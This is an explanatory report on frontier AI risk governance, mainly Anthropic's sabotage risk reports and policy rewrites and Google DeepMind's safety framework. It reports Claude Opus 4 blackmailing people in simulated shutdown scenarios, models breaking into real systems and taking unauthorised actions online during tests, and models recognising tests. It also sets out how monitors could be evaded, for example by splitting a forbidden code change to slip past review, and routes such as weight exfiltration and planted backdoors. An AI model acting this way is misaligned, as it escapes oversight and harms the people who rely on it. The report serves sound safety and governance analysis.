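Anthropic practised writing an affirmative case before any model required one. In October 2025, it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, based on evidence up to 20 August (Anthropic, 2025). The report stated that Opus 4 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, so no decision under the policy depended on the report. Staff and customers were already using the model when the report was published.

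Anthropic used "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It put this risk at "very low but not negligible" and did not agree on a numerical probability. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they chose the name "risk report" because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it met a target set in advance. The policy, however, required an argument that the risk was acceptable.

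The pilot rested on three claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next, although it might still act badly in rare, isolated situations.

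To test the second claim, Anthropic gave Opus 4 a harmless main task and a harmful side task, and checked whether it could complete the side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. In a second test, it had to do deliberately poor machine-learning research without a weaker monitor catching it. It generally either sabotaged the work obviously often enough to be caught, or did work good enough to count as adequate. A third test measured whether it could sabotage a system rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. It did very badly in the conditions most like real use, but better when monitored and unmonitored situations were obviously different. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability on any of the three tests.

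For the third claim, Anthropic relied mainly on an alignment audit that used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction. In extreme simulated situations, Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed people it believed were about to shut it down. It nearly always described such actions openly, and Anthropic found no sign of a hidden goal that persisted across settings. In two earlier exercises, auditors using similar methods had found misbehaviour that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. This is evidence that the methods can work, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises naturally.

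#### Routes to harm and the limits of monitoring

Anthropic then examined nine ways in which a misaligned Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe. Most involved use inside the company. The model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide backdoors in code, tamper with the training data of later models, copy its own weights to an outside server, or keep an unmonitored copy of itself running on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic rated the protections against each route as weak, moderate or strong. It considered leaks of confidential information the least well protected route, but also the furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm. In one small test, the model found documents exposing serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company and leaked nothing in any of 110 runs.

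Anthropic monitored a large majority of staff use of Claude Code, its programming agent, but it checked the logs afterwards rather than blocking actions. Experimental agents often had wider access and less monitoring. Anthropic estimated that monitoring most internal use, with the ability to interrupt the model, could reduce the risk more than tenfold. The low risk rating therefore depended heavily on the model's limited ability and apparently benign goals.

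The closest thing to a gate on internal use was in the report's conditions for covering later models. A new model needed an alignment audit before wide use inside or outside the company. Small-scale use could begin earlier if people directly supervised any action with real-world effects. These conditions determined whether the report's conclusions still held, but breaking them would not have breached the policy. Anthropic concluded that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Both newer models had shown signs of recognising when they were being tested, which could undermine the kind of audit the pilot relied on.

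#### The outside review

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts of the risk report and other material. An internal team also reviewed the risk report. Bowman and colleagues write that both teams endorsed the stated level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

By questioning Anthropic, METR also found a weakness in the evidence. Training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful thoughts in its written reasoning, which would make a monitor that reads the reasoning less useful. Anthropic's staff had misunderstood one another about this, and that became clear only when METR asked. METR's involvement helped speed up changes to Anthropic's training practices. This is good evidence that an outside reviewer can find problems the company has missed, although METR still had to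 take many of Anthropic's statements on trust.

### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

Four months later Anthropic wrote another report, this one intended to meet the AI R&D-4 standard. Anthropic published it on 10 February, according to its *System Card* (2026), which describes Claude Opus 4.6 and the tests on it. Anthropic had already used the model internally and then released it. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, staff by then used it more than any other model, including in settings without a human operator.

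Anthropic wrote the report because it had promised, in the documentation for Opus 4.5, to write one for every later frontier model that was more capable. It said it did not want compliance to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". It did not give as a reason that Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, or even that it could not rule this out. Anthropic had decided to meet the AI R&D-4 reporting standard without settling that question. In practice, the result resembled the rule that Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not show otherwise.

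The stated level of risk was again "very low but not negligible", but Anthropic now supported it with four claims:

- Models trained by its current methods were relatively unlikely to have dangerous, consistent misaligned goals.
- Its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
- Opus 4.6 had only limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace and to carry out complex long-term plans, which made ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

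Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. The model's limitations therefore offered less protection than they had in the pilot, so Anthropic's argument had to rely more on evidence about the model's goals.

Part of that evidence came from earlier models. Opus 4.5 was similar in training and ability, and many people had used it without reporting signs of a consistent hidden goal. Anthropic acknowledged that this reasoning could not establish the safety of every future model. It also conceded that a misaligned model might do nothing suspicious for many months, though it thought this very unlikely without an earlier failure that gave warning.

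Anthropic also examined whether training had rewarded seeking power. It asked Opus 4.5 to score each reinforcement-learning environment from 0 to 100 on how strong an incentive it gave to seek power or broad influence over the world. The grading failed for a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. This check covered far more material than people could easily have read, but it was not independent of the argument from earlier models, because both relied on Opus 4.5 being trustworthy.

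Experiments on deliberately misaligned models provided a different kind of support. Researchers struggled to train a model to hold a bad goal consistently and hide it well. In one case, they needed intensive extra training just to stop the model from readily confessing. If such a goal is hard to create on purpose, a small accident in training is less likely to create one. But most of these experiments used models weaker than Opus 4.6, so they provide less assurance about what a more capable model might learn to hide.

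Anthropic was less confident that Opus 4.6 would never adopt a dangerous goal in some narrow set of situations. Its tests could miss those situations, so it relied more on monitoring and security for this risk. Anthropic said it would worry much more about sabotage if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, as senior employees do. It would then consider serious harm "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and the monitoring in place.

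The published affirmative case for Opus 4.6 was not a precondition for staff use or release. Anthropic's alignment assessment drew partly on monitoring of pilot use inside and outside the company. Such an assessment can inform a decision to expand or end staff use, but it cannot all be ready before staff use begins. The full report was not ready before release either, though Anthropic could still have restricted or withdrawn the model if the report had reached a worse conclusion.

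METR published its outside reviews of the report on 12 March 2026, more than two weeks after Anthropic had replaced version 2.2 of its safety framework with version 3.0. The reviews covered versions of the report dated 11 February and 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly in the February version, though more analysis would have helped in places.

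## Anthropic since February 2026: risk reports in place of most gates

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with a complete rewrite. The new version dropped the promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable, and the requirement to write an affirmative case for a model that could do a junior researcher's work. Instead, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it considers its models and why it is going ahead with them. It made four smaller updates to the policy by July. Later in the year, Anthropic paused some training, delayed its next model and limited how new models may help to build their successors, although the policy did not require it to.

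### Company plans and industry recommendations

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advances. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

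Anthropic therefore lists two sets of measures for each capability threshold. It plans to carry out the first set whatever its competitors do. The second is what it recommends the whole industry do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. For help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the two sets are nearly the same, because Anthropic promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections and expects these to satisfy the recommendation. The sets differ more on security. As GovAI points out, protecting model weights against theft by states is now only a recommendation, though version 2.2 required it at the AI R&D-5 threshold.

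Anthropic also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic reports whether it meets them and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. In April it reported that it had met two, by launching its planned long-shot security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

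Version 3.1, also from April, clarified that Anthropic can still pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, but any company can do that. Under version 2.2, an outsider could have accused Anthropic of breaking its policy if it had kept training a model without the required safeguards. Now the outsider could usually only disagree with Anthropic's judgement. GovAI adds that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes unilaterally.

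### What a Risk Report must cover

For each model a risk report covers, Anthropic must present evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, describe the safeguards, assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide on development and deployment. They need the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. That approval is a gate, but Anthropic has not specified a level of risk at which the board or the trust must refuse it.

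Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each risk report to cover every model that is publicly available on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report must also cover a model that only staff use if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. It must always cover an internal model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

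In version 3.0, Anthropic compared internal models with its public ones instead. Suppose it describes a risky unreleased model in an August report and gives staff an equally risky one in October. Under the earlier wording, Anthropic would probably have had to cover the October model because it was riskier than any public model. Under version 3.4 it need not, unless the model does large-scale autonomous research. This avoids repetition when two models are alike, but models with equal abilities can learn different goals in training, so an analysis of one does not establish how risky the other is.

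#### The 30-day rule

If Anthropic determines that a new internal model is much riskier than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the model within 30 days, without waiting for the next Risk Report. The period begins when Anthropic makes the determination, even if staff are already using the model. If staff began using a model on 1 March and Anthropic reached its conclusion on 10 April, the analysis would be due on 10 May, and staff could use the model throughout those 70 days.

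The next Risk Report must also review decisions to deploy such models internally, including whether they still look reasonable given new information. Before deployment, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for approving "relevant" decisions based on Anthropic's risk assessments. Some review therefore takes place before internal use, but Anthropic does not specify what evidence the officer needs or what result would prevent the model from being used.

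Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

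Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. This comes closer to a gate because the analysis accompanies the release, but Anthropic only has to publish the analysis, so even an unfavourable one would meet the requirement.

#### Outside review

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review if a report covers a model above its AI research threshold and the published version omits too much for an outsider to judge the conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report.

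METR examined part of the first Risk Report, from February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of the report that included five passages absent from the public version, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

### The two thresholds that concern misalignment

The row "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" in Anthropic's table covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately able to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. It applies only if these traits together make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects it to apply first to models used widely inside a major AI company, because they could influence how the company trains their successors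 and the evidence it uses to judge their safety.

This threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do, so a model could cross it without becoming more capable if the company gave it wider access. This makes the threshold better suited to misalignment risk than one based only on test scores.

For this row, Anthropic plans to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk in its Risk Reports. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument may rest mainly on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, a developer would probably need some combination of limits on access, code review, monitoring, tests showing that models cannot sabotage work unnoticed, and evidence that they are not inclined to try.

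The recommended argument is much like the old affirmative case, but meeting that standard is now an aim for Anthropic rather than a duty. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continually but says it cannot guarantee this, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

#### The AI research threshold

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's models could cross the threshold for automated research in two ways. They could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or progress in AI could accelerate dramatically, probably because AI was automating the research.

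Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as at least a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares the observed or expected rate with two baselines: the rate it would otherwise have expected, and the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, so that progress would likely speed up further if the trend continued.

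As with AI R&D-5, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of compound growth into one. In Anthropic's example, a developer uses three times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain. At double that rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, because progress also depends on other things, such as the supply of computing power.

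In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not treat its models as having crossed the threshold if AI only offset a slowdown in research from another cause. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI's contribution to research keeps it at 9-fold. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, since 3-fold yearly growth takes two years to produce a 9-fold gain, but progress is no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace.

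That is reasonable for detecting a sudden acceleration but a poor measure of the opportunity for sabotage. The AI researchers in this example might be writing much of their successors' code, and a hidden fault would be just as harmful in a year of ordinary progress. Anthropic would have to address that risk under the row on high-stakes misalignment, where its own commitment is to report.

If its models cross the research threshold, Anthropic promises further measures, including comprehensive records of its critical AI development, automated checks of those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and systematic alignment assessments. It also recommends that the industry treat safety evidence at this level as possibly corrupted, since the models might have produced much of it.

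### When Anthropic must still delay

Appendix A of the policy contains the remaining duties to delay development and deployment. They apply to "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic uses only for models above the AI research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
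| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | To match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models | Yes, until it has done so |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

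Neither duty to delay applies if even one competitor is close behind with a highly capable model and weak safeguards. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, and it may also be the most likely one. The duties also do not apply to a model below the research threshold, however misaligned it appears, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

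Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Under version 2.0, uncertainty was a reason for stronger safeguards, but Appendix A does not require Anthropic to delay if it cannot establish what its competitors are doing.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second periodic Risk Report on 14 August. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, Anthropic repeats the new rating and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents.

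In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's 186-page risk report claim by claim. The report's coverage date was 15 July, the earliest the 30-day limit allowed, and he considers a month a long time at the current pace of development. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review.

#### Unreleased models

The August report covers two unreleased Anthropic models, labelled Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely inside or outside the company. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned to use it only internally. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. It was only 1.5 points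 ahead on a general capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress.

Axios reports that Anthropic staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for work such as coding. Anthropic told Axios that it often trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release and that Model 2 was one of them. Mowshowitz thinks the company may have built Model 2 specifically for internal tasks, or may have considered it too capable or dangerous to release. If danger was the reason, withholding the model would reduce the risk of misuse but do little about the risk of sabotage inside Anthropic, where staff were already using it.

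#### The argument about misalignment

Anthropic divides misalignment by whether it already knows of the problem and by how widely the problem occurs. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of situations, so testing should usually reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment occurs only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. This leaves three sources of risk: known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each source, Anthropic multiplies three quantities:

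*risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

It then argues that expected harm from known misalignment is low, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely and, with less confidence, that expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is also low. It rates safeguards as likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from pervasive misalignment that testing has missed.

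Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has an unknown pervasive goal, a 10 per cent chance that such a goal would lead to catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and safeguards that would stop half of those catastrophes. The risk is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. If the model is in fact good at acting covertly, clean test results are less reassuring, so the chance that it has such a goal might be 5 per cent, and the safeguards might stop nothing. This one mistaken assumption would then raise the risk tenfold, to 0.05 × 0.1 × 1, or 1 in 200.

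Mowshowitz accepts that the models probably lack strong covert abilities for now, but he finds the evidence less convincing than Anthropic does because a model that recognises a test might hide its abilities. He also rejects the claim about pervasive misalignment, because if testing has missed the problem, the company is unlikely to have protected itself against it. He is not much reassured when misalignment depends on context either, since the context might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

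Anthropic's evidence includes pilot use by staff, which Mowshowitz considers valuable if the company monitors it properly. Anthropic therefore bases part of its case for wider use on limited internal use, as it did for Opus 4.6.

#### Harm from internal and external use

The report assesses internal and external use separately. Anthropic considers external use less dangerous than internal use where misalignment is known or context-dependent. The report's list of eight ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe, which Anthropic had already used in February, helps explain why. As in the Opus 4 pilot, most of these ways, such as weakening safety research, involve Anthropic's own work. Only the last two concern sabotage inside other AI developers and major governments.

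The list includes only deliberate harm. Mowshowitz objects that an AI system can also do serious damage as a side effect of pursuing another aim, and he regards the events that led OpenAI's agents to attack the company Hugging Face in July as an example. He adds that ruling out eight foreseen dangers gives limited assurance about one nobody listed.

Anthropic relies on noticing misbehaviour, and its own incidents also make that approach look less reliable. Mowshowitz notes that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations and broke into real systems in three cases. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

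Anthropic nevertheless made admissions in the August report that it could have avoided. According to Mowshowitz, the company disclosed that it had trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour, and that unmonitored, unrestricted agents had once had access to sensitive resources. He had doubted the value of Risk Reports, but disclosures like these changed his mind.

### Pauses and delays that the policy did not require

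The break-ins led Anthropic to interrupt part of its training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately tested the models without cyber safeguards, and that an error in an outside firm's test environment had given them internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's own tests, where it had been given internet access deliberately. Over the summer, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks.

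None of the thresholds in version 3.4 would have required that pause. The concern was what the models had done during testing, not a new level of capability, and Appendix A does not address stopping training after an incident.

Anthropic's delay of its next model, announced on 30 November, was a precaution. Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Pre-training is now due to start in January, at least six weeks late, while smaller research projects continue. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Anthropic will postpone again if its safety and security improvements are insufficient by then.

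During the delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It now requires its most sensitive models to run on tightly restricted computing clusters, and it is reviewing its reinforcement-learning environments and pre-training data to improve alignment. These preparations address misalignment as well as theft, the main concern when earlier versions of the policy could stop training.

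Anthropic also held back the general release of some new models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models, both internally and commercially, had caused "costly delays". Anthropic appears to have held the models back mainly because of misuse. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, describes Anthropic as waiting for better misuse classifiers, and points out that it had released updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

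#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also trying out a restriction on one kind of internal use. When it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. During that time, staff may use the model for safety and security research if Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. According to Mynavi News, the wait gives human researchers time to study the new model, and Amodei describes it as a first step towards a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement.

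It makes sense to begin with this use, because a model with a hidden goal could do lasting damage by influencing its successors. But an unexpected problem may take much longer than two weeks to appear. The wait could also end before Anthropic had published anything about the model, since it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses much greater risk. Anthropic also lists safety research as a target for sabotage, and the exemption leaves that risk in place.

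The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research. It also argues that outsiders cannot verify the training delay, because they never saw the original date and will not see pre-training begin. It accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something. The company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The objections are also weaker if the independent evaluators can check these points. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access. Their findings would need to be made public to settle the matter.

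### The dispute over version 3

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, defended it in a detailed post. GovAI reports that he acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from implied commitments to pause. He emphasised how much effort the ASL-3 protections had required, argued that the strongest level of security against states was not currently possible, and did not expect sufficient regulation. On this view, a company that retained the implied commitment to pause would eventually have had to break it or fall behind.

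Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of its old thresholds, because doing so could lead to a pause or very expensive safeguards. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The determination may have been correct, but it shows how much could depend on the judgement of a company with a stake in the result.

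GovAI's analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They agree that the collective action problem is real and had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They prefer an open admission to a promise the company would not keep, and they value the new information about internal models. Still, they think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A report of high risk would attract less attention than a pause or a broken promise to pause. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

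Mowshowitz is less willing to let companies revise their rules. He expects that when a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold. He argues that the developer should follow the rule anyway, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also questions the assumption that Anthropic must stay at the frontier to do good. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but accepts that a company behind the frontier can also do this to some extent. If so, Anthropic would lose less influence by pausing than the argument for version 3 suggests. It would still lose access to the most advanced models for safety research, and it gives that access as another reason to keep up.

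The pauses of 2026 support Karnofsky's position in one respect, because Anthropic slowed down although no rule forced it to. But Anthropic chose the timing, length and conditions of each pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the November announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, and that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. A binding commitment would matter most if a pause put the company far behind its competitors, because the pause would then be harder to sustain.

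GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have kept more unconditional commitments with fairly little downside, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability level. If the approval requirement also covered staff use, the board would have to approve a model like Model 2 before staff could use it.

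## Google DeepMind: safety cases for release and large-scale internal use

Google DeepMind revised its framework three times in the two years after publishing it. In February 2025 it made an approved safety case a condition for making a dangerously capable model generally available. That September it set the same condition for large-scale internal use of models that can speed up or automate AI research. In April 2026 it set its first condition for models able to evade human oversight. Continuing to train a model still depends only on the security of its weights. Version 3.1 appears to remain in force, since Google assessed its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026 against a type of threshold introduced in that version.

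### Version 2.0: approval before general availability

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework did not specify which capabilities needed a safety case. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes a single procedure for every model that reaches a critical capability level in a misuse domain. Staff develop safeguards and write a safety case arguing that these have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body reviews the case, and the company makes the model generally available only if the body approves. The company keeps reviewing the safeguards and the case after release.

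General availability is a narrow trigger for approval, so Google could have argued that it did not yet need approval to offer a preview to 200 selected customers. Version 3.0 closed this gap by requiring a review before any external deployment. Version 3.1 added an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. Google DeepMind may skip the capability assessment for these releases if its reviewers would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a threshold.

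### The instrumental reasoning levels

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also covered deceptive alignment, for which it set two levels of instrumental reasoning, meaning reasoning about how to achieve a goal. A misaligned model could use such reasoning to work out how to keep people from stopping it. Version 3.0 kept both levels under the broader heading of misalignment.

| Level | What the model can do | Mitigation in version 3.0 |
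|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning in high-stakes internal use |
| 2 | Do this well enough that the company cannot detect or rule out the danger even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs | None yet; research continues |

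Suppose an agent notices that engineers review only code changes longer than 50 lines, and splits a forbidden change into two short ones. A model that can do this reliably might be at level 1. If it plans the split in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), a monitoring program can flag the plan. At level 2, the model could do the same without writing anything that revealed the plan. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it did not expect monitoring to remain sufficient if models became much better at such reasoning, and that it did not know how likely this was.

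Google DeepMind called the levels exploratory in version 3.0 because its approach to misalignment was new and the company expected to change it substantially. It left misalignment out of its list of domains where severe risks were most likely to arise, and recommended no security level for models that reached either threshold. It also set no risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which the company treats a model's risk as acceptable for further development or deployment.

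Without such criteria, no decision depended on whether a model had reached level 1. The company wrote only that it "may" apply a monitor, so it could have released a level 1 model without one and still followed its framework. The company reasonably admitted that the method was immature, but this left the framework with no binding check on the danger these levels described.

### Version 3.0: safety cases for internal use

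Google DeepMind set binding conditions for two levels of AI research ability. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

For both levels, Google DeepMind required a safety case, approved by its reviewers, before external release and before large-scale internal deployment. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that such models posed dangers beyond misuse, because they might act without direction and developers would probably use them to build and deploy other AI systems. The requirement was the company's first condition on internal use that took misalignment into account.

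The safeguards might include limits on what the model can access, monitoring, audits and alignment training. The safety case would cover how well these worked, how likely the model was to misbehave, and any past incidents. For misuse, the company may also count it in a model's favour that a rival has publicly released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. It does not list that factor for the research levels, which makes sense because a rival's poor safeguards do not reduce the damage a misaligned model could do inside Google.

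Google DeepMind did not define "large-scale" in version 3.0. The term could refer to the number of employees using a model, the number of agents running or the amount of computing power used. The company could reasonably have called a trial with 500 engineers either large or small.

The acceleration level causes a different problem. A model could hardly speed up AI progress substantially without extensive internal use, so by the time a model reaches this level, the use that the safety case should precede might already have happened. Google DeepMind can partly avoid this by acting on its alert thresholds and tracking how much its own research is accelerating. The automation level depends on what a model can do, so testing could show that a model has reached it before the model is widely used.

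Google DeepMind promised a risk assessment for a new frontier model's first external deployment, and version 3.1 keeps that trigger. The company says it also runs parts of the process throughout development, but it sets no deadline tied to the first internal use. A model that was never released externally, like Anthropic's Model 2, might therefore not get the full assessment that would show whether it needed a safety case.

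### Version 3.1: a condition for misalignment

In April 2026, Google DeepMind merged misalignment and machine-learning research into one domain. It also introduced tracked capability levels, which mark risks of significant but not severe harm. One of these, Stealth and Situational Awareness, reuses the definition of instrumental reasoning level 1 almost word for word. The ability it describes had marked a critical level in September 2025 and now marked a less serious one, but decisions depended on it for the first time.

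Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the misalignment risk that remains with its safeguards in place. Reviewers must find that risk acceptable before external release or high-risk internal use. If they do not, the company says it will add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring. A formal safety case is required only at the critical levels.

The company can meet the condition by showing that safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or by judging that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make misalignment a material risk. The second option allows evidence of good alignment to replace monitoring altogether. That evidence would need to be strong, because a model at this level might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

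Google DeepMind dropped instrumental reasoning level 2 without a direct replacement. The next levels up are now the research levels, where the company expects misalignment risks to be greater. But a model could learn to hide its reasoning from a monitor before it could automate a research team's work. Version 3.1 has no separate threshold for the ability to hide reasoning, although the periodic assessments could take it into account.

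#### From large-scale to high-risk use

Version 3.1 also replaced "large scale" internal deployment with "high-risk" internal deployment, which it defines as a release to Google employees for uses that could enable severe threat scenarios, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating machine-learning research. Under this definition, a single agent that maintains Google's login systems could need approval, while 50,000 employees drafting emails with the same model might not. The new definition suits misalignment risk better, since one agent with sensitive access may be able to do more damage than thousands of copies without it.

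Google DeepMind explicitly exempts internal deployment from the requirement for deployment safeguards against misuse. It considers background checks, access restrictions and similar controls enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model. The following conditions now apply to a model that has reached one of the thresholds.

| Threshold reached | Further training | Ordinary internal use | High-risk internal use | General release |
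|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical level for misuse | Adequate security | Adequate security | Adequate security | Adequate security and an approved safety case |
| Stealth and Situational Awareness | Adequate security | Adequate security | Adequate security and approval of the remaining risk | Adequate security and approval of the remaining risk |
| Critical level for AI research | Adequate security | Adequate security | Adequate security and an approved safety case | Adequate security and an approved safety case |

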